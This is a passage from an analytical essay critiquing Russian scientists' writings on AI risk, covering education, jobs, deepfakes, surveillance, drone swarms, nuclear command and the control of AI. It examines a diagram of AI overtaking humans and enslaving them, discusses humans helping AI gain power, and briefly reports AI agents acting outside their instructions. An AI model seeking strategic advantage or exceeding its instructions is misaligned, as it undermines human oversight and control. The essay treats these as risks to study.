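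Russian institutions now share the concern. Melnikova (2026), in *Как ИИ меняет сферу образования* ("How AI Is Changing Education"), reports that universities are bringing back oral exams, and that an institute in Sochi has stopped requiring law undergraduates to defend a thesis. According to Priemskaya (2026), in *Интеллект как искусство* ("Intelligence as an Art"), the education minister, Sergei Kravtsov, warned in November that uncontrolled use of AI can harm pupils' results, and also announced a neural network for the education system. Lvova (2026), in *Эксперты назвали причину опасений родителей по поводу использования ИИ в учебе* ("Experts Name the Reason for Parents' Fears about AI in Schoolwork"), cites a poll in which about 46% of Russians would not let children use AI for school assignments and another 30% would allow it only in some subjects.

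Ivanov and Malinetsky also warn of a "paradox of removing the teacher". By their figures, Russian schools have 681,693 teachers and need 250,000 more, so about 27% of posts are unfilled. More than half of pupils use private tutors. They blame officials who thought computers could replace teachers, and say two years of remote lessons during the pandemic disproved this. They quote the mathematician Alexei Savvateev, who mocks the banker German Gref for offering screens to schools that have no one to teach.

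But the 2025 article gives a simpler reason for the shortage, which is that tutoring is easier than school teaching and pays better. On that account, screens were brought in to replace teachers who had already left.

The article also traces the collapse of Russian schooling to reforms that began more than thirty years ago, long before chatbots. It cites the 2018 international PISA tests as proof that the NATO countries defeated Soviet education in every post-Soviet state. But in its own table, Russia scores 488 in mathematics, against an average of 489 for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Estonia, a Soviet republic until 1991, ranks eighth in the world with 523.

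### People without work

Malinetsky's "late Rome" argument begins with Kai-Fu Lee's forecast about American jobs, which is stated more strongly in the later papers. In the 2020 paper, the forecast is that AI will be technically able to replace 40–50% of US workers within 10 to 15 years. In the 2025 and 2026 papers, it is that half of US workers will actually lose their present occupations. The difference matters because employers can take decades to adopt a technology after it becomes able to do the work.

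Ivanov and Malinetsky expect hundreds of millions of "superfluous people" if AI raises productivity as much as its supporters hope. They say that only 1–2% of people are able and willing to do creative work, and that the rest would live like the Roman poor, who demanded bread, shows and handouts and lost the ability to defend themselves. The 2025 article cites Edward Gibbon for the claim that barbarians first took Rome because its citizens were busy with a theatrical performance or thought the attack was none of their business. But in Gibbon's account of the sack of 410, the Goths repeatedly besieged and starved the city before someone inside opened a gate at night.

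A European survey reported in the 2020 paper gives reason to doubt the comparison with the Roman poor. Only 7% of respondents thought they would work less if they received a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether they work or not, and 20% said it would help them gain new skills. People may predict their own behaviour badly, but the survey is better evidence about modern workers than the Roman example is.

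So far, the American labour market looks nothing like the forecast. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026) put unemployment at 4.0%. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reported Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 layoffs that companies had blamed on AI since May 2023, or roughly one job in 800. Lee's book came out in 2018, so his deadline falls between 2028 and 2033. He could still be right, but the change would have to be extremely fast.

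*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses payroll records to track employment in jobs where AI can do much of the work, such as programming and customer service. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in these jobs had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work, while older workers were largely unaffected. Other explanations remain possible, but if AI is the cause, employers are removing the entry-level jobs at the bottom of Malinetsky's ladder and will have fewer experts later.

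Malinetsky's own example of a machine replacing a worker is Vera, a Russian recruiting robot. According to the 2025 article, Vera handles 1,600 calls a day, while a human recruiter manages 40 to 50, and costs about a tenth as much. But phone calls are only part of hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer, or a choice between the two, while human recruiters made all the decisions. Applicants interviewed by AI received 12% more job offers, and 17% more of them were still in the job a month later. Malinetsky wants people to use AI for limited tasks like this one, and here it did well.

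### Forged voices and social control

The "paradox of authenticity" is that better AI makes it harder to tell what is real. Malinetsky and colleagues describe a fraud in which a caller with the boss's face and voice mentions something that only the boss should know, then asks for a small favour. They say that acquaintances of one of them lost a flat to this kind of fraud. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of colleagues.

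The article's other example is doubtful. It credits AI with the success of the pranksters Vovan and Lexus, who got a British minister to repeat an insult to Britain. The pranksters told The Verge in 2021 that they had used make-up, not AI, for an earlier impersonation that many people took for a deepfake. Ivanov and Malinetsky also put the world's losses from cybercrime in 2025 at $10.5 trillion, more than the GDP of any country except the US and China. This number is a forecast that the company Cybersecurity Ventures published in 2020. Victims in the US reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024. Many victims never report the crime, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

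Malinetsky thinks Western elites intend to govern this "world of children" through surveillance. His main evidence is a list in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* by Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum. According to the list, by 2025 10% of people would wear clothes connected to the internet, 90% would use smartphones, and a trillion sensors would be online. The 2025 article presents these as milestones that humanity is supposed to pass on the way to an "electronic prison". The 2020 paper calls the trillion sensors "observers", although a sensor may only measure the temperature of a fridge.

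The list is a forecast from *Deep Shift*, a 2015 World Economic Forum report based on a survey of more than 800 technology executives and experts about when they expected each change. Schwab gave the share who expected each one by 2025, which was 91% for connected clothing but only 45% for an AI machine on a company's board. He also listed possible harms, including surveillance and lost privacy. Ivanov and Malinetsky come closer to treating the list as a forecast in 2026, when they call the items "expected" turning points and remark that forecasters are always in a hurry. Even so, they describe Schwab's project as a new model of strict social control.

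Surveillance can be dangerous without a plan from Davos. The best example in the lectures is a social rating that combines tax and police records with purchases, online activity and face recognition. People with a low rating may lose access to loans, plane tickets or private schools. The lectures take this example from an article about China. Chinese courts do bar people who ignore judgments from planes and high-speed trains, but China has no single national score for every citizen.

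Ivanov and Malinetsky call the use of such systems a civilisational choice. The European Union made that choice with a ban on social scoring that took effect in February 2025. Semenov (2023) described a draft of the ban in *Искусственный интеллект в обществе* ("Artificial Intelligence in Society").

### What people should still know for themselves

Alexei Semenov, a mathematician and education specialist in the Russian Academy of Sciences, has a very different idea of competence. He thinks of a person as an "extended personality" that includes their tools. In his view, someone with hundreds of phone numbers stored online knows them, because they are in an external memory. He recalls that Socrates expected writing to destroy knowledge. He also celebrates a 2023 decision, which he had sought for decades, to allow calculators in the ninth-grade maths exam.

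According to Semenov, a qualified person can ask the right question and pick the useful answer out of many. Malinetsky and colleagues think a serious profession requires mastering about 10,000 pages. They point to the physicist Lev Landau, who personally examined people on his course of theoretical physics and found research posts for those who passed.

The disagreement is about whether someone can pick out a good answer without knowing much about the subject. The radiologists' results suggest this is hard, since the least experienced were the worst at noticing a bad suggestion. Semenov partly allows for the problem. He wants children to discover and check knowledge for themselves from primary school on, and he worries that generated text will bury reliable sources. He proposes an "Ark of Knowledge" at Moscow State University, where scholars would vouch for the contents.

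Yuri Chekhovich, who heads a laboratory at the Academy's Institute of Control Sciences, takes a position between them. His column *Общество готовых ответов* ("A Society of Ready-Made Answers", 2026) is about using AI to strengthen human intellect and support education. But he also warns that people who constantly pass intellectual work to a machine may develop weaker skills, as Nedyuk (2026) reports in *Ученый спрогнозировал влияние ИИ на уровень образования* ("Scientist Forecasts AI's Effect on the Level of Education"). This agrees with the Turkish experiment, in which the effect depended on the chatbot's design.

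In his proposals for schools, Malinetsky says little about how to use AI. He and his colleagues would leave details until pupils need them. This is closer to Semenov's view than one would expect from the 10,000 pages. They propose a subject called "human studies", with Plutarch's biographies instead of endless wars and dates. They would also put doctors and psychologists in schools, let teachers remove disruptive pupils, and bring back science fiction and big goals. They would abolish the national school-leaving exam and let universities choose their own students.

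In his lectures, Malinetsky calls education a privilege for those who really want it, and says that Russia is too poor to educate large numbers of people for whom it has no jobs. This conflicts with the rest of his argument, because he expects people without jobs to become idle and easy to manipulate, which would make them the ones who need that education most.

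## Machine warfare and the danger to civilisation

Malinetsky expects armies to be the first to hand their decisions to machines, because in battle the slower side loses. Malinetsky and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a squadron sails at the speed of its slowest ship, and that in many weapons systems the slowest ship is now the human. People can do less than the equipment around them and also need protection.

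The next step, in their view, is a swarm of robots that organise themselves around a shared task. They imagine silicon "locusts", tens or hundreds of thousands of micro-robots that people could not stop and only other machines could fight.

Ivanov and Malinetsky give military AI only two sentences in their 2026 paper. They predict "unmanned wars" and say that if the Second World War was a war of motors, the next wars will probably be wars of reconnaissance-strike complexes run by AI. Soviet planners were already using that term in the 1980s for systems that link target-finding sensors to weapons, so the new element is AI control. They refer readers to Malinetsky's 2025 article in the defence industry's journal for details.

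### Swarms in theory and in Ukraine

The forecast is old. In 2018 The Economist's *Getting to grips with military robotics* predicted that autonomous robots and swarms would change the nature of warfare. The locusts probably come from Stanisław Lem, a Polish science-fiction writer Malinetsky often quotes. In the 1980s Lem wrote a mock-scholarly essay on the weapons of the twenty-first century. In it, armies of artificial insects replace soldiers, and a country can't tell an attack from a natural disaster.

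Malinetsky (2023) named this second idea too, warning of "wars with an unknown enemy" in *Развитие и освоение компьютерного пространства и стратегическая стабильность* ("The Development and Mastery of Computer Space and Strategic Stability"), the expanded text of a talk to systems analysts.

American military writers describe the same pressure on the human operator. Zweibelson (2023) writes in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* that people are moving from "in the loop", where they make decisions with the AI, to "on the loop", where the AI takes more responsibility. Klare (2024) wrote in *The Killer Robots Are Here. It's Time to Be Worried* that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza had already brought the first drone versions of "killer robots" to the battlefield.

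By 2025 machines were fighting machines in Ukraine, where small interceptor drones hunted Russian attack drones. But human pilots still steered most drones, and swarms contained only a few drones. In *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* (September 2025), the Wall Street Journal described a Ukrainian unit that usually sent out three drones together. A person approved the strike, and the drones coordinated when each would attack.

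Chinese companies have flown more than 10,000 drones at once in light shows, so numbers alone are not the obstacle. But those drones follow rehearsed paths, and nobody is jamming their signals or shooting at them. Defenders also may not need their own swarm. In a 2025 demonstration, the American company Epirus disabled 49 drones with a single microwave pulse. Malinetsky was right about the direction of change, but people are not yet powerless against swarms.

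### Nuclear decisions at machine speed

His most serious warning about war, from 2020, concerns nuclear weapons. Akhromeeva, Malinetsky and Posashkov quoted the technology analyst Sergei Karelov, who said that control systems were gradually switching to "AI against AI" because it is faster. Since the Cuban missile crisis, leaders had relied on a direct line that let two people talk quickly. Karelov said two AI systems could talk sixty million times and exchange two billion questions. The three replied that this would be the end, because disaster is only a matter of time once a computer error can decide the fate of the world. They quoted Lem's remark that unbelievably fast systems make mistakes unbelievably fast.

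The best evidence for this view is a case where human slowness helped. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve more missiles and correctly reported a false alarm. Malinetsky and colleagues don't mention this benefit of slowness in their 2025 comparison of the human being to the slowest ship.

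Disaster is "only a matter of time" if the yearly risk stays the same. A 1% risk each year gives a 63% chance of disaster within a century, and the chance keeps rising towards certainty after that. But if the risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a twentieth every year, the chance that disaster ever happens is only about 18%. Steady work to reduce the risk can therefore make a permanent difference.

The three authors did propose such work. They pointed out that the leading powers had banned chemical and biological weapons, agreed to keep weapons out of space and limited their nuclear forces, and they wanted equally effective measures for AI. The biological ban is a discouraging model, though, because the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. Inspectors would find AI even harder to check, because a drone that needs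 a pilot's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write them, and the governments left open whether they will be binding. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that the United States wanted a nonbinding agreement and that Russia has also resisted binding rules. Malinetsky's own government is therefore one of the obstacles to the kind of ban he and his co-authors held up as a model.

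### The intellectual cross

Ivanov and Malinetsky describe a slower route to disaster with a diagram that Ivanov first published in an article subtitled "Servant or Master?". The horizontal axis is time and the vertical axis is IQ. A line for AI rises past a line for *Homo sapiens*, and the diagram has three phases:

- Training: people teach AI.
- Parity: people and AI learn from each other.
- Uncertainty: AI has a strategic advantage and turns people into servants or slaves, if it still needs them at all.

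The two authors call this a catastrophic scenario, not a forecast. The diagram has no dates or data points, so nobody can use it to tell which phase we are in.

IQ is also the wrong scale, partly because the machine scores are doubtful and partly because test makers periodically reset the human average to 100. The human line would therefore stay flat even if people were losing competence, as Malinetsky believes they are.

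Machines overtake humans at different tasks at different times. They beat the best humans at chess twenty years before they did so at go, and neither victory gave them power over anyone. To gain a strategic advantage, a machine might need to surpass humans at persuasion, planning or running an organisation, and it could do so in a different year for each.

The diagram marks a "point of no return", which Ivanov and Malinetsky also call a bifurcation point. In his 2023 talk, Malinetsky explained bifurcation with the equation x² − λ = 0. If λ is below zero, the equation has no real solution. If λ is above zero, it has two, √λ and −√λ, and in a real system small accidents determine which one the system follows. A bifurcation is a change in the set of possible outcomes, so two lines crossing on a graph is not a bifurcation. To show that there is a point of no return, Ivanov and Malinetsky would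 need to explain why people could not take back control after being overtaken, which the diagram doesn't do.

### Whether people would have to allow it

Their explanation is that AI would not seize power itself but would have help from people, since history shows that some people always side with the winner. They also think the ruling elite wrongly expects to go on steering society after AI is everywhere. They give the example of Stargate, the $500 billion American AI infrastructure programme that Donald Trump announced in 2025.

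This is plausible up to a point. A system that made its users richer or won their wars would give each company or ministry its own reason to obey it, so it would not need force. But Malinetsky's favourite story about Soviet computing suggests that people who would lose by a machine's success may fight it, at least while they still can. In the 1960s the cyberneticist Viktor Glushkov proposed OGAS, a national computer network for managing the planned economy. In the 2023 speech, Malinetsky said that officials killed the project because they feared for their jobs and power.

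The claim that AI would not act by itself has held up less well. In 2026 AI agents acted outside their instructions without a human accomplice, as METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). These actions were very far from taking power, but they show that AI does not always need human helpers.

Ivanov and Malinetsky also say it is obvious "from fundamental principles" that AI can be a master, a prophet or a rival only if Man allows it, but they don't state the principles. Thousands of companies, armies and governments, rather than a single "Man", decide separately what to allow, and a cautious majority can't stop a reckless few without some means of enforcement.

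Malinetsky's own smoking-room example gives a good reason to doubt the claim. In it, the employees all voted for a plan they thought was nonsense. Humanity could likewise allow itself to lose control through many small decisions that each seemed sensible, even though hardly anyone wanted the result.

### The risk rule

The most useful tool in the 2026 paper is a simple rule for choosing between projects. Ivanov and Malinetsky trace it to marine insurance in the fifteenth century, when no trading house could afford to pay for a failed expedition alone:

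S = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p_N x_N = Σ pᵢxᵢ

N is the number of possible scenarios, pᵢ is the probability of each one, and xᵢ is the gain or loss if it happens. The best project has the highest S. According to the paper, leaders often dismiss scenarios they consider "very bad" or "almost impossible", and this has repeatedly led to great trouble.

Suppose a project has a 99% chance of gaining 100 and a 1% chance of losing 20,000, while a safe alternative is certain to gain 40.

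| Option | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|
| Project, all scenarios counted | 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 20,000 | −101 |
| Project, rare loss ignored | 1 × 100 | 100 |
| Safe alternative | 1 × 40 | 40 |
| Project, loss cut to 2,000 | 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 2,000 | 79 |
| Project, chance of loss cut to 0.1% | 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 20,000 | 79.9 |

A leader who ignores the rare loss picks the project, even though it is a much worse choice. The leader will probably seem to have been right, because someone who runs ten such projects has a 90% chance of never seeing the loss, and may conclude that the people who warned about it were foolish.

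Ivanov and Malinetsky list three ways for risk managers to respond: remove the worst scenarios, make them less likely, or improve the gains and losses. Either change shown in the last two rows of the table makes the project better than the safe alternative. The rule is therefore a strong argument for spending money on safety first, but not an argument against developing AI.

In this example, the project and the safe alternative are equally good when the chance of the loss is about 0.3%. If the loss were ten times larger, they would be equally good at 0.03%. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe anywhere near that precisely, and Ivanov and Malinetsky don't try. They admit that the probabilities, the losses and even the list of scenarios are incompletely known, but say that the estimates improve with time. They also cite a principle of Russia's emergencies ministry, that people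 must learn from every catastrophe. This works for floods and factory fires, but nobody would be left to learn from a catastrophe that ended civilisation.

### An assistant, and who would supervise it

Ivanov and Malinetsky's remedy is to treat AI as an assistant with a clear, specific list of tasks. They introduce it with advice from *The Three Musketeers* to put a servant straight away in the place where you want him. Malinetsky and colleagues had recommended much the same in 2025, calling for an assistant whose powers people define and regulate.

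This is sensible advice for a hospital or a tax office. A system that only reads X-rays is easier to test than one that may do anything, and its mistakes do less damage. But neither paper names a regulator, an inspection or a penalty. The new ministry that Malinetsky proposed in the 2023 speech would build up the computer industry, and a ministry responsible for an industry's growth is badly placed to restrain it. The United States had this problem with its Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974.

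Malinetsky himself gives reasons not to rely on Russian officials. In *Цифровая экономика, искусственный интеллект, развитие электроники в контексте государственного управления* ("The Digital Economy, Artificial Intelligence and Electronics in the Context of Public Administration"), Malinetsky (2020) argued that Russia's federal strategies for AI and electronics rest on the Davos idea of a fourth industrial revolution, which he regards as a plan for social control. Ivanov and Malinetsky add that a government can't get honest feedback until it finds out who is lying and why. An AI regulator would depend on such feedback.

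The rule also fails to cover the weapons he describes. A drone that finds and destroys tanks has a very short list of tasks, but the important question is whether a person must approve each strike. If humans really are the slowest part of the system, commanders will be tempted to drop that requirement. An assistant rule for war would have to specify which decisions a machine may never make, even when waiting for a person means losing.

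### Restraint and the race

Malinetsky also wants Russia to be an AI superpower alongside the United States and China. In the talk to systems analysts, he quoted Vladimir Putin's 2018 statement that falling behind is the main threat and "our enemy". In that talk, the speech and the 2026 paper, he also cited Putin's prediction that the leader in AI will rule the world. By Malinetsky's figures, the spending increase he proposed in 2023 would take Russia to between 57% and 83% of China's level, if Chinese spending did not grow.

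He considers this compatible with restraint. In the speech he said that the Soviet Union and the United States were able to cut their nuclear warheads more than fourfold because their arsenals were comparable. He thinks the same applies to computer security, and that Russia must therefore become much stronger before it negotiates.

This is partly true. The first treaty limiting strategic missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up. But equality is not always necessary. Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons unilaterally in 1969, and many countries that could not launch a rocket signed the 1967 treaty on outer space. Treaties can also break down between equals. Malinetsky said in 2023 that the United States had left almost all arms control agreements, but he didn't mention that Russia had suspended its part in New START that February. New START was the last treaty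 limiting the two countries' strategic warheads.

Catching up would also take a long time. By his own account, Russia was about 20 years behind in chipmaking and officially hoped to be 10 years behind by 2030. If serious agreements have to wait until Russia has caught up, they will come well after the dangers he wanted the world to deal with in 2020.

Stavrovsky (2021), in *Равновесие Винера и технический прогресс* ("Wiener's Equilibrium and Technical Progress"), is more pessimistic about technology races. He describes an "inventor's dilemma", modelled on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two rivals are developing the same dangerous technology. Both will probably continue, even if they understand the danger and can make a deal, because each fears the other will go on alone. He concludes that such technologies are almost inevitable and that people should look for ways to offset the harm.

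Malinetsky's demands that Russia spend far more on AI and that it limit what AI does are compatible in civilian life, where AI could be kept to narrow jobs in hospitals and factories. They conflict in war, because a country that limits its weapons alone puts itself at a disadvantage that he considers unacceptable. Only an agreement with rivals would resolve the conflict, and he places that at the end of the arms race. He also never weighs the risk of falling behind against the risk of AI itself, although his rule is meant for such choices.

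### How his account of the danger changed

In 2020 Akhromeeva, Malinetsky and Posashkov described a danger to all of humanity from accidents with fairly crude machines. They reported with approval a conversation in which the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the physicist Max Tegmark agreed that people were behaving like irresponsible gods. Harari and Tegmark feared that primitive AI would wreck the economy, politics and human life in a hybrid war between nuclear powers. They did not expect a revolt of the machines or a superhuman AI.

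In the 2023 speech, "civilisation" mostly means Russia, which Putin calls a "state-civilisation", and the main danger is that it will fall behind. Malinetsky said that better electronics would have spared the Russian army many problems in Ukraine. The only harm he attributed to AI itself was job loss. This probably reflects his audience of diplomats more than a change of mind, because in the other 2023 talk he also warned of total social control, unmanned wars and a "New Middle Ages".

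In 2025 Malinetsky and colleagues asked whether people would become "hostages of AI", and whether people, at least as they are now, would be needed in the future at all. They thought the threat to culture was as serious as the exhaustion of natural resources. In their view, infantilisation and social control lead to catastrophe without war.

By 2026 Ivanov and Malinetsky were presenting the machine's superiority as a danger in itself. Harari and Tegmark had told people not to worry about an AI that surpasses and manipulates them, but Ivanov's diagram, the intellectual cross, depicts almost exactly that. Large language models had appeared in the meantime, and Ivanov and Malinetsky credit them with the breakthrough in AI. Because the diagram is Ivanov's, it is uncertain how much of the change in view is Malinetsky's own.

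The meaning of "bifurcation" also changed. In 2020 it was a reason for hope, since a small, well-aimed effort at such a point can change the course of history, but in the 2026 diagram it is the point of no return. In their abstract, however, Ivanov and Malinetsky warn of the collapse of a society's culture, education and science, which is a milder disaster than slavery. They don't say which outcome they think is more likely, or how likely either one is, so nobody can apply their risk rule to them.
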